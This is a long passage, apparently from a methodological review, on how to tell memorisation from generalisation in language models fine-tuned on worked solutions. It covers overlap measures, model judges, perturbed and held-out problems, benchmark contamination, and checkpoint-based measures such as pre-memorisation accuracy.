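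With 256 attempts and only a few natural ways to write a short solution, some of these matches probably happened by chance. Lewkowycz and colleagues then removed the samples above a given BLEU score and recalculated accuracy by majority vote, which takes the most common answer among the remaining samples. Accuracy didn't drop much even when they kept only fairly dissimilar solutions. They conclude that outputs very similar to the reference solutions don't explain the model's performance.

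Removing suspicious solutions and recalculating accuracy is useful in any study of copying because it shows how much the copies affect the score. It can't rule out paraphrased copying or answer recall, which the filter misses. In Minerva's case, the reference was also a published solution that the model may never have seen. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the training web pages for 100 of the problems and found none. They also tested the model on modified problems. For a fine-tuned model, the comparison is more precise because the exact training solutions are available.

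### Comparing steps instead of words

One can look for paraphrased copying by comparing only the mathematics. A program extracts each equation or calculation, replaces names with neutral labels, removes trivial differences, and compares the resulting sequence with that of the training solution. In the example, "A" and "Guest 1" both become "person 1", and dropping the factor of 1 turns 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 into 5 × 3 = 15. The near copy and the paraphrase then have the same equation as the training solution.

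A correct solver who had never seen the training solution would often write that equation too, so the baseline for this measure is high, especially on problems with one standard method. A match is stronger evidence of copying when it includes something unusual, such as an unnecessary step, an odd order of cases or an error that later cancels out. The program also has to be adapted to the type of problem, and mistakes in extracting equations can make copies look different.

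Replacing every number with the same symbol finds templates that the model has reused with new values. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) used this idea to look for overlap between training and test questions. It looked for

- identical text after basic clean-up
- identical text once digits are ignored
- a shared run of 32 words
- a shared run of 13 tokens
- an Indel similarity of at least 75 out of 100

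Pairs that matched on any one of these went to review, and the confirmed cases included near-duplicates and questions with only the numbers changed. The paper's training method beat a comparison method by 19.6 percentage points on the flagged questions and 25.1 on the rest, so the overlap doesn't explain its advantage.

Ignoring numbers is riskier with solutions than with questions. A model that has learned the pairing method will write 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 for eight people, in the same form as its training solution. A check that ignores numbers would count this correct use of the method as evidence of copying.

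### Asking a model to judge

Another language model can read both solutions and judge whether one copies the other. This can detect paraphrases, reordered passages and borrowed mistakes that token counts would miss. However, the result depends on the model's instructions, and like a human reader, it has difficulty telling a copied plan from a standard method.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, used judges in a setting close to fine-tuning on worked solutions. Their system takes eight attempts at a problem, briefly trains a small add-on to the model on them, and then has the adapted model solve the problem without the attempts in its context. The adapted model could be reciting one of the attempts instead of solving the problem.

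Wu and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to problems where at most three of the eight attempts were correct. Three judges (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) each read the problem, the attempts and the final solution, and labelled the solution "memorization" or "consolidation". "Memorization" meant near-verbatim reproduction of one attempt's reasoning and answer, and "consolidation" meant reasoning built or corrected from several attempts. By majority vote, the judges labelled one of the 100 solutions as memorisation.

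If the 100 solutions are independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share is about 0.2% to 5.4%. The system used greedy decoding, so random early divergence can't have hidden the copying. But the definition covers only near-verbatim copying, and a close paraphrase of a single attempt fits neither label well. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the judges recognise a planted copy, so the judges' error rate is unknown.

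The same paper has stronger evidence that doesn't rely on a judge. On average across ten test sets, the adapted 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 23.6% of the problems where all eight attempts ended in a wrong answer. It could not have solved these by faithfully copying one of the attempts.

Judging also takes a lot of compute. For each verdict in this test, three large models had to read ten texts, and training solutions of 10,000 tokens would make those texts much longer. A practical compromise is to use judges only on a random sample and on the pairs flagged by measures that need less compute, and to mix in planted copies and independent solutions to estimate the judges' errors.

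### Reproducing text that was removed from training

All the token-based measures above assume that a model which memorised something will produce text that overlaps with the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the models the first 25 tokens of each document and checked whether they produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

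They then deleted these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. When they removed only exact occurrences, the new model could still complete about 40% of them. When they removed every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, it still completed about 1%.

Liu and colleagues found no sign of creative generalisation in these completions. For every sequence they looked up in the data, they found near-duplicates that the filter had missed, for instance because a few words or punctuation marks differed. Most of the completions that remained under the stricter filter were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. An exact match therefore doesn't prove that the model saw that exact text, and the model may have memorised a close variant even when a search of the training data finds no match.

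Liu and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 copies of a recent text of about 1,000 characters, with many tokens replaced at random. Even with every second token replaced, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the original word for word. The altered copies share no long token sequence with the model's output. Liu and colleagues regard this as a counterexample to goldfish loss, a method used to train Apertus that omits some tokens from the loss to prevent verbatim memorisation.

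Several solutions by one teacher to the same problem can act as altered copies of each other, although they differ much more than the copies in this experiment. A model trained on ten of them could learn their common content and write an eleventh version that overlaps little with any one of them. Searching for near-duplicates of the problem and pooling its training solutions reduces the risk of missing such copying, but no choice of *n* removes it.

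### Memorised tokens in new reasoning

A model can also rely on memory for single tokens inside a solution that matches no training example. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* introduces STIM, a method for measuring this in relation to the model's original training data, not its fine-tuning data.

STIM measures how closely the model's probabilities at a given token follow word frequencies in that data. For the local score, it finds the longest run of preceding tokens that appears in the data followed by the chosen token. It then takes the model's 20 most probable candidates for that position and counts how often each follows the same run in the data. The score is the rank correlation between the candidates' probabilities and these counts. A score near 1 means that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that follow the run more often. Two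 other scores are based on how often words occur together in the data, one using influential words from the problem and the other using words from earlier in the solution.

In one example, the model had to count how often a fruit appears in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for earlier parts of the solution and 0.03 for the problem. The model apparently took the number from a common phrase instead of counting.

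The STIM study took incorrect solutions by OLMo 2 13B, found the first faulty step in each, and had GPT-4o mark the wrong tokens in that step. The local score was the highest of the three for 67% of those tokens on ordinary school word problems and 44% on calculations with rare number formats. Across all tasks, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong in 31% of cases, compared with 14% for a token picked at random.

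These results are correlations. A frequent continuation is often the correct one, so a high score doesn't prove that the model failed to calculate. Lewkowycz and colleagues point out that good mathematical solutions depend on remembered facts, such as square roots, and a solver who recalls that 5 × 3 is 15 is still applying a method. STIM also requires a searchable copy of the original training data, which nobody outside the developer has for most fine-tuned models, including those built on Qwen2.5.

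## Testing the model on changed and held-out problems

Comparing texts cannot rule out the possibility that a model has recalled the answer. A model that recalls the 15 in the pairing problem and writes new working each time has a duplicate rate near zero and an accuracy of 100%, but it hasn't shown that it has a method for solving the problem. This objection applies to the experiment on *M* because Chen and colleagues measured their low rates on problems the model had been trained on.

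Correct answers with unsound working are common enough to matter. Minerva's developers read the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 100 MATH problems and estimated that 8% of the correct answers came with wrong or incomplete reasoning. The share was below 5% for the easiest problems and 30% for the hardest. It was also about 30% for problems where the majority vote was wrong and only one of 256 samples had the right answer. Some of these answers may have been guesses rather than memorised answers, but a count of problems solved at least once, like the one by Chen and colleagues, includes both kinds.

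Overlap can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a model that generalises look as if it has memorised. To write 1994 in Roman numerals, one subtracts 1000, 900, 90 and 4 in turn and writes M, CM, XC and IV. A model that has learned this procedure from uniform training solutions will produce nearly the same text every time. Its duplicate rate on trained problems may approach 100%, even though it can convert any number. Distinguishing a learned method from a stored answer requires testing the model on problems whose answers it cannot have stored.

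### Five kinds of new problem

The table shows five ways to depart from the pairing problem, in a sensible order for running the tests.

| What changes | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | Eight people split into four pairs | 105 |
| The wording only | Six chess players are matched up for three games | 15 |
| A condition | Six people split into three pairs, but A and B refuse to be partners | 12 |
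| The problem, within the same type | Nine people split into three groups of three | 280 |
| The length | Twenty people split into ten pairs | 654,729,075 |

Changing the numbers in a problem is the best first test, because it directly checks for answer recall. A model that answers 105 can't have copied that answer from the solution for six people. It may have reused that solution's wording and filled in new numbers, but it needs the method to fill them in correctly.

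When the model gets a changed problem wrong, its answer can suggest why. If it answers 15 again, it has probably recalled the old answer. If it answers 95, it has more likely made a slip in a longer calculation. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction in a test with altered rules of arithmetic. It counts a wrong answer as a *reversion error* if it is correct under the ordinary rules, and as a *novel error* if it is wrong under both sets of rules. Anyone who runs a number test should report the share of wrong answers that equal the old answer, which is easy to compute.

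The new version may also simply be harder. Researchers can address this by writing two versions of every problem before training and tossing a coin to decide which goes into the fine-tuning data. The trained and held-out versions are then equally difficult on average. If the fine-tuned model solves 80% of the versions it trained on and 60% of the others, the 20-point gap is the effect of training on those exact versions.

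In an early test of this kind, Minerva's developers randomly chose 20 MATH problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved by majority vote, and edited each by hand, changing either the numbers or minor details of the wording. Accuracy before and after the edits was correlated, with no clear bias towards the original version. Choosing problems the model already solved should have favoured the originals, which makes the lack of a clear bias somewhat more reassuring. But 20 problems are too few to detect a small effect, and the model had not been fine-tuned on them.

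Changing only the wording is a weaker test, because a memorised answer, such as 15 for the chess players, is still correct. A pass shows only that the model recognises the problem in other words, though a model that fails must have depended on the original phrasing, whether it had stored an answer or a method. The wording test is still worth running as a control for the number test. If accuracy falls by 20 points in both tests, the model may just be sensitive to unfamiliar text, so the fall after changing the numbers is poor evidence that it recalled answers.

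### Knights, knaves and a memorisation score

Xie and colleagues ran both tests on thousands of Knights and Knaves puzzles, which a program can alter and solve. Everyone in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Bob would be a knight. But then his statement would be true and Ann would be a knight, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave.

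If Bob instead says "We are not both knights", the solution reverses. His statement is true whichever of the two is the knave, so he must be the knight. The puzzle looks almost the same and takes the same kind of reasoning, but the memorised answer is now wrong for both people.

Xie and colleagues' program makes such changes automatically. It stores each statement as a small tree of claims such as "Bob is lying", joined by *and*, *or*, *not*, *if* and *if and only if*. It then either replaces a whole statement or replaces a single claim inside one. A solver tries every assignment of roles, and the program keeps an altered puzzle only if its solution differs from the original. Four other changes affect the presentation:

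- unusual names for the people
- a different pair of words for "knight" and "knave"
- a different order of statements
- swapped definitions, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth

They fine-tuned Llama3-8B for 50 epochs and GPT-4o-mini for five, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a given number of people. Some models trained on worked solutions and others on answers alone. To measure memorisation, Xie and colleagues combine a model's accuracy on a set of puzzles with its consistency ratio CR, which is the share of the solved puzzles that it still solves after a change:

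$$\text{memorisation score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1-\text{CR})$$

Suppose a model solves 90 of the 100 puzzles it was trained on, and still solves 54 of those 90 after they are altered. Its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency ratio is 54 ÷ 90 = 0.6, and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. The score is the share of all puzzles that the model solves in the original form but not in the altered one, here 36 out of 100.

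Xie and colleagues say that a low score indicates reasoning only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing scores zero, the same as a model that solves every puzzle in every form. Unreliable reasoning can also raise the score. A model that has memorised nothing but solves any version of any puzzle with probability 0.5 has a consistency ratio of 0.5 and a score of 0.25. Scoring the model on held-out puzzles gives a baseline for this effect. In the experiments, scores were generally higher on trained puzzles than on held-out ones, so unreliability alone does not explain the higher scores.

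On eight-person puzzles from the training set, the memorisation score was around 50% under various changes. It was higher for larger puzzles, and GPT-4o-mini generally scored lower than Llama3-8B. Changes to the logic produced higher scores than most changes to the presentation. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can understand a puzzle when it is reworded. But a model that recognises a reworded puzzle and recalls its answer would show the same pattern.

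Swapping the definitions of knight and knave had the largest effect. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score reached about 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models still answer as if knights were truthful, despite the new definition, so these results probably have little to do with memory of individual puzzles. Because a high score can come from a tendency the model had before fine-tuning, a test that contradicts such a tendency should not be the only one.

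As training went on, the memorisation score and accuracy on new puzzles rose together. This can happen because the score also rises when a model solves more trained puzzles. For example, if accuracy on trained puzzles rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and the consistency ratio from 0.2 to 0.6, the score rises from 0.24 to 0.36, even though the share of solved puzzles that the model can still solve after a change has tripled. In the experiments, too, the share of solved puzzles that the models could no longer solve after a change fell while the score rose.

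Training on wrong answers gave further evidence that the models learned something general. Xie and colleagues changed at least one person's role in every training answer, and Llama3-8B still got better at new puzzles. Reciting these wrong answers could not have helped. However, most of them still had some roles right, and the model may have learned from those. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers to five-person puzzles were wrong, but it did when at most half were wrong.

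Xie and colleagues also tried to predict from text alone which solved puzzles a model would fail after a change. Their classifier used word counts and text lengths from the puzzle, a reference solution and the model's own response. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random puzzle that the model fails after the change above a random one that it still solves, so guessing gives 0.5. For three-person puzzles, the AUC was 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on worked solutions, and 0.63 for both models fine-tuned on answers alone. The text contains some signs of memorisation, but not enough to replace testing the model on changed puzzles.

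### Changing a condition

When A and B refuse to be partners, A has four possible partners instead of five, and the answer becomes 4 × 3 = 12. A model that has only learned to multiply descending odd numbers will still answer 15. Passing this version is therefore better evidence of generalisation than passing the eight-person version, because the model has to identify which step the condition changes. A model that fails may be applying a routine that works for any number of people without checking that it fits, so a failure doesn't show that the model recalled an answer.

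Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, tested whether models check the conditions under which a theorem applies. They asked models whether Pythagoras' theorem applies to a triangle and varied one of its angles, so that "yes" was correct only at 90°. In a second version, the question contained the words "right angle" even when the angle was something else. Models often gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" at other angles, and the misleading words strongly affected these probabilities. In another test, models had to identify the right angles in a drawing of a circle and a tangent. Ordinary fine-tuning on problems with solutions made them more likely to pick the wrong angles.

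Peng and colleagues then changed the training data. They extracted about 6,400 rules from the solutions in the MATH training set and recorded when each rule applies, which objects in a problem its terms refer to, and cases where it fails. They also built chains of two to five rules. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of held-out problems.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on solutions | Fine-tuned on rules |
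|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |

Fine-tuning on solutions hurt both Llama models but helped Mistral, so it does not always damage performance on new problems. On one other test, LiveBench, the smaller Llama model scored higher after training on solutions (45.4%) than after training on rules (42.4%). Peng and colleagues conclude that what a model memorises matters more than whether it memorises. Their comparison supports this only in part, because the rule data include conditions and counterexamples that ordinary solutions omit, which may account for some of the gain. The scores also come only from held-out problems, so they don't show how much of the training data each model memorised.

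O'Brien and colleagues change the rules of arithmetic. Their program takes calculations from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and applies one of nine transformations. For example, + may mean multiplication, every result may change sign, or the digits of each number may be reversed. The model sees solved examples and has to infer the rule. Without examples, most models got about 20% right, because ordinary arithmetic gives the correct answer that often. Any test that changes numbers needs to be checked for this overlap, since some changes leave the old answer correct. For instance, rotating the digits of 52 by two places gives 52 again.

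O'Brien and colleagues found that, with 512 examples, GPT-5 reached 87.2% and Qwen2.5 72B reached 51.1%. Qwen2.5 72B got 81.7% when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples, so much of its difficulty was in finding the rule rather than applying it. As the number of examples grew, its reversion errors became rarer on most transformations and its novel errors became more frequent, which suggests that more of its errors were failed attempts to use the new rule.

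They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on all nine transformations and compared its gains on the training items with those on new items. Accuracy on training items rose by up to 60.6 percentage points. Gains on new items were mostly much smaller, and accuracy on them fell by 21.4 points when two digits swapped places. The exception was changing the sign of the result, where accuracy rose by 46.8 points on training items and 55.1 on new ones. When they left this transformation out of training, accuracy on it still rose by 31.3 points.

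O'Brien and colleagues attribute the exception to the simplicity of the rule, but the way they generated the data may also contribute. A change of sign is the same in every problem, whereas a swap can involve any two digits, and all the training data came from a single random seed. A model that has learned to swap 2 and 8 will do worse than before when the new problems swap 1 and 7. Training problems should therefore vary everything that the test will vary, or the test may measure the effect of a narrow choice of training examples instead of memorisation.

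### Held-out problems and longer ones

A held-out problem of the same type tests whether the model can use its method without a trained problem to adapt. Splitting nine people into three groups of three requires the same idea as the pairing problem, but the calculation is 28 × 10 instead of 5 × 3. One correct answer could be due to luck or contamination, but high accuracy on many such problems is good evidence that the model has a method that works for the type. Memorisation is only one of several possible causes of a failure.

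*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows how much the outcome depends on the procedure. The study used nine types of puzzle from a public competition, which generated its training and test problems with the same programs. Its author wrote a solver for each type, turned the solver's steps into worked solutions and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on them. The training solutions used different values from the test problems, so the model could not pass by recalling an answer.

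The fine-tuned model solved at least 99% of held-out problems in each of four types: Roman numerals, unit conversion, falling objects and a simple letter cipher. Solving any of these means looking something up or calculating it, then moving on to the next step. The model's accuracy was 68% on puzzles about a hidden rule for changing eight binary digits.

The result was very different for puzzles in which symbols stand for digits and the meaning of each operator is also hidden. The solver guesses an assignment, checks it against all the examples and goes back when it finds a contradiction. It solves about 71% of these puzzles. The model solved only 1% to 7%, although the author tried eleven ways of writing the solutions and also used reinforcement learning. In one run the training loss fell to about 0.001 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.999 for each correct token in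 the training solutions, but the model still could not solve most new puzzles.

The written solutions show what went wrong. In lines where the model ruled out a possibility, its arithmetic was right 97% to 100% of the time, but the conclusion followed from that arithmetic in only 16% to 57% of cases, depending on the type of line. In one line the model calculated that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the digit it needed, then wrote that nothing matched and discarded the correct operation. It had learned what such a line looks like but not when to write it. This is a subtler form of copying than any described so far, because the numbers are new and correct while the conclusion is a stock phrase.

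The failure cannot be attributed to memorisation alone. When the prompt revealed which digit each symbol stood for, and the model had trained on problems in that form, accuracy on the same 42 puzzles rose from about 3% to 57%. Revealing half of the key had almost no effect. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model without this fine-tuning, solved only 5% of the original puzzles within the same token limit. The task is hard to do in one pass from left to right, so a model may fail it whether or not it has memorised anything. The evidence comes from one set of puzzles with a single training run per setting, so it remains uncertain exactly which procedures transfer.

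The competition's winners avoided the search by training their model to memorise a catalogue of 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols, each with a short list of possible rules and digits. They also trained it to check only those candidates in its working. Their system scored 92% on the hidden test across all the puzzle types, compared with a median of 85%. The catalogue is memorised, but it works on puzzles outside the training data, so it counts as generalisation under the definition used here. A model that passes a held-out test may therefore still rely on memorised material that is useful beyond the problems it trained on.

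Longer problems test whether a method works beyond the sizes seen in training. Even a sound method loses accuracy with length, because each extra step is another chance for error. If each step is correct with probability 0.98, a three-step solution is right 94% of the time and a ten-step solution 82%, so a gradual decline is not a sign of memorisation. A sudden collapse just past the longest trained problem suggests that the model learned a procedure for particular sizes, unless the solutions were cut off by the token limit.

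Xie and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on puzzles with a given number of people generally improved on puzzles with more or fewer people. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Neither luck nor stored answers can explain this result, because random guessing would succeed once in 256 attempts and there are about 10²⁴ different puzzles of this size. However, when the 10,000 training puzzles came with worked solutions, the model sometimes got caught in a loop on easier, two-person puzzles and never reached an answer.

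### When held-out problems are not new

A held-out set is useful only if its problems are new to the model. Developers usually check this by searching the training data for matching text, which misses rewritten versions of the test problems. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such a version a *semantic duplicate*. It has the same logical core as the test problem, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

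They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates of the programming problems in MBPP and CodeForces. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the CodeForces problems, although they searched only 1% of the data from the first stage of training. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half: MuSR (mystery stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (short Python tasks). They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half, using either the original problems or reworded versions, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Then they tested it on the original problems from both halves. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, it shows only one of several kinds of rewording.

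| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: held-out half | Reworded: trained half | Reworded: held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, training on reworded problems raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, stayed at about 28%, so the gain on the held-out half isn't enough to show that the model became much better at solving mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalisation*, meaning that the gain extends to new problems from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The model may have learned how MuSR stories are constructed, or how Claude works through them.

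The other two benchmarks show that the effect varies. Rewording barely helped on ZebraLogic, and a stronger version that combined three kinds of change lowered accuracy on both halves to about 28%. The ZebraLogic test was also flawed because Olmo 3's earlier training data contained exact copies of about half the puzzles. On MBPP, accuracy on the held-out half rose by 7.2 points, but each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Accuracy also rose from 55.3% to 67.0% on HumanEval, a related benchmark, so the improvement extended beyond MBPP.

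The evidence from TrueDetective is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, around 24%. A test that is too hard for the model can't show improvement unless the improvement is large. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a control benchmark on which the model already does well above chance.

They also tested a more realistic amount of reworded data by mixing 500 reworded MuSR problems, four for each problem in the trained half, into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten epochs, accuracy on the held-out half was 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning on clean data in all three models. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the accuracy of the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth epochs.

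The held-out results of Chen and colleagues deserve the same caution. They found a gain on OpenMathReasoning, the source of their training problems, but not on the other three test sets. This could be shallow generalisation, although the other three sets may have been too hard or too small to show a gain.

A better held-out test includes problems from at least one source not used in the training data. Where a program can generate the problems, as with Knights and Knaves, it can produce new ones after training. For a fixed collection, the developers should look for rewritten versions of the same problem before they split it, and keep all versions on the same side of the split. Text matching alone won't find most of them. Spiesberger and colleagues used a model that represents each text as a list of numbers to retrieve the problems closest in meaning, then had a language model judge whether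 each pair was the same problem. The language model missed some duplicates, including about 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem covers only part of the other, so even a careful search gives only a lower bound on the number of duplicates.

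## How copying and accuracy change during training

Suppose a fine-tuned model recites the training solution to the pairing problem in every sample. It may have done so ever since it first got the answer right, or it may have solved the problem in its own words after one epoch, then moved towards the training wording over the next eleven because matching it kept lowering the loss. A single measurement at the end gives an accuracy of 100% and a duplicate rate near 100% in both cases, although only in the second has the model shown any sign of a method. Telling the two apart requires saving copies of the model during training (checkpoints) and measuring accuracy and copying at each.

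### Accuracy before memorisation

Kang and colleagues built a measure on this idea. For every trained problem, they track how often the model gets the right answer, sampling at a temperature of 0.8, and how closely it has fitted the training solution. They judge the fit by perplexity, which needs no comparison of texts. For a problem *x* and a training solution *s* with *n* tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{Perp}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\log P(s \mid x)\right)$$

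This is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gives every token of the solution a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 1.05 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.95. Kang and colleagues treat a solution as memorised once its perplexity is no higher than a threshold *p*. (One sentence of their preprint prints the inequality the other way round, but the formulas make the intended direction clear.)

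They then count accuracy only while the solution is not yet memorised. At epoch *m*,

$$\mathrm{MaskedAcc}_m(x) = \begin{cases}\mathrm{Acc}_m(x) & \text{if } \mathrm{Perp}_m(x) > p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the pre-memorisation train accuracy is

$$\mathrm{PreMemAcc}_m(x) = \min\left\{\max_{m' \le m}\mathrm{MaskedAcc}_{m'}(x),\ \mathrm{Acc}_m(x)\right\}$$

This is roughly the model's best accuracy on the problem before it memorised the solution. The minimum covers the uncommon case in which accuracy falls later.

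The table shows results for the pairing problem at five checkpoints of an invented training run, with 20 generated solutions per checkpoint and *p* set to 1.2.

| Epoch | Correct solutions | Accuracy | Perplexity | Masked accuracy | Pre-memorisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 2.6 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 12 | 60% | 1.9 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 15 | 75% | 1.4 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 19 | 95% | 1.1 | 0% | 75% |
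| 5 | 20 | 100% | 1.02 | 0% | 75% |

On another training problem, the same model might score 5% for three epochs, then jump to 100% as it memorises the solution. Its final accuracy would be the same on both problems, but its pre-memorisation accuracy on this one would be only 5%.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on the maths datasets GSM8K and MATH, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs and the amount of data. Several runs reached nearly perfect accuracy on the trained problems, yet their test accuracy differed widely. Pre-memorisation accuracy, averaged over the trained problems, predicted test accuracy much better. Its R², the share of the variation in test accuracy it accounts for, was 0.94 on GSM8K and 0.95 on MATH for Llama, and 0.97 and 0.88 for Gemma. The published version, *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*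 (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2025), gives an R² of at least 0.9.

Kang and colleagues tried a range of values for the threshold *p* and kept the one that best predicted test accuracy, so the fit looks better than it would if *p* had been fixed in advance. This selection doesn't fully explain the fit, at least for Llama on GSM8K, where a threshold chosen from one to three training runs also worked on other runs, and one chosen on half of the test questions worked on the other half. Anyone who uses the measure with a new model or dataset still needs some test scores first to set *p*. The test problems also came from the same source as the training problems, so the result doesn't rule out the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues describe.

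The measure is also informative about single problems. Kang and colleagues added "First" or "We know that" after a trained problem, which forced the model to continue from an opening that the training solution didn't have. Accuracy was almost perfect on the original prompts but fell after these additions, and it fell much further on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. This test takes little work and suits any problem with a high duplicate rate. If the model can still solve the problem from a different opening, it doesn't depend on reciting the solution from the first token.

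Low scores can also show which new training data to collect. Over five rounds, Kang and colleagues selected the problems with a pre-memorisation accuracy below 75%, had a GPT model rephrase them, added the new versions to the training data and retrained. This method needed about half as much data as random selection to reach a given test accuracy on GSM8K. On the easier MATH problems, with DeepSeekMath 7B, it needed about two-thirds as much.

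### A duplicate rate at every checkpoint

The duplicate rate could replace perplexity in this measure. What follows is a proposal, and it would need testing. At each checkpoint, sample *K* solutions to every trained problem and count those that are correct and not copied:

$$A_m(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[y_i\ \text{is correct}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[d(y_i)\le\tau]$$

Here *d(yᵢ)* is the duplicate rate of a generated solution, and τ is the highest rate that still counts as not copied. *A_m(x)* replaces the masked accuracy, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

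The duplicate rate can be used to classify each solution separately, whereas perplexity classifies only the problem as a whole. Suppose three of the 15 correct solutions at epoch 3 in the table are copies. The perplexity is still above the threshold, so the original measure counts all 15 and gives 75%. The version with duplicate rates counts 12 and gives 60%. This version also does not need the model's probabilities, and τ can be set from the baseline overlap, for example at the rate that only 1% of unused teacher solutions exceed. Setting τ this way would avoid fitting it to test scores, but the measure might then predict test accuracy less well.

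This proposal is limited by solution length. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is 1.01 at any length, but the expected duplicate rate falls from about 63% for a 100-token solution to the 1% calculated earlier for a 10,000-token one. The replacement should therefore work on short school problems but fail on long reasoning, where it would still classify a memorised solution as the model's own. For long solutions, 12-gram containment or a duplicate rate from greedy decoding would be a better criterion. No version, including the one based on perplexity, detects answer recall.

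Taking the best of several checkpoints also inflates the score. If the true accuracy is 50% at five checkpoints and the model generates 16 solutions at each, the highest of the five measured accuracies will be about 64% on average. One remedy is to choose the best checkpoint using half of the solutions and measure its accuracy using the other half. Checkpoints should be most frequent in the first few epochs, when Slack and Al Moubayed saw memorisation rise most sharply.

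### Memorising more without losing accuracy

A model's duplicate rate can rise without the model getting worse at new problems. Chen and colleagues remark that their model generalised better as it overfitted, and Xie and colleagues saw accuracy on new puzzles rise along with memorisation.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports larger experiments in which every model processed 51,200 training examples. Some models trained once on 51,200 different examples, while others went through a small set many times. The table shows average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each row describes separately trained models. Token accuracy is, as before, the share of training tokens that match the model's top prediction.

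| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B: accuracy | Olmo3-7B: token accuracy | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% | 21.8% | 88.5% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 29.1% | 96.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 25.7% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% | 100% |

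Olmo3-7B improved until it had almost completely memorised its training solutions, then levelled off. Qwen3-4B memorised faster, peaked at eight epochs and lost more than half of its accuracy by 128 epochs. Extra memorisation may not be the only cause of that fall, because the runs with more epochs also used fewer different examples. The paper recommends using token accuracy to decide when to stop adding epochs.

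Much of the rise in accuracy from 17% to 39% came from models learning to finish their solutions, so it overstates how much the repeated training improved their reasoning. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their solutions within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% for models trained for 32 epochs, and an unfinished solution has no final answer to mark. If the 24% holds for the one-epoch model in the table, about 70% of its finished solutions were correct, compared with roughly 44% for the 32-epoch model. This doesn't show that the one-epoch model reasoned better, because models tend to finish their solutions to easier problems.

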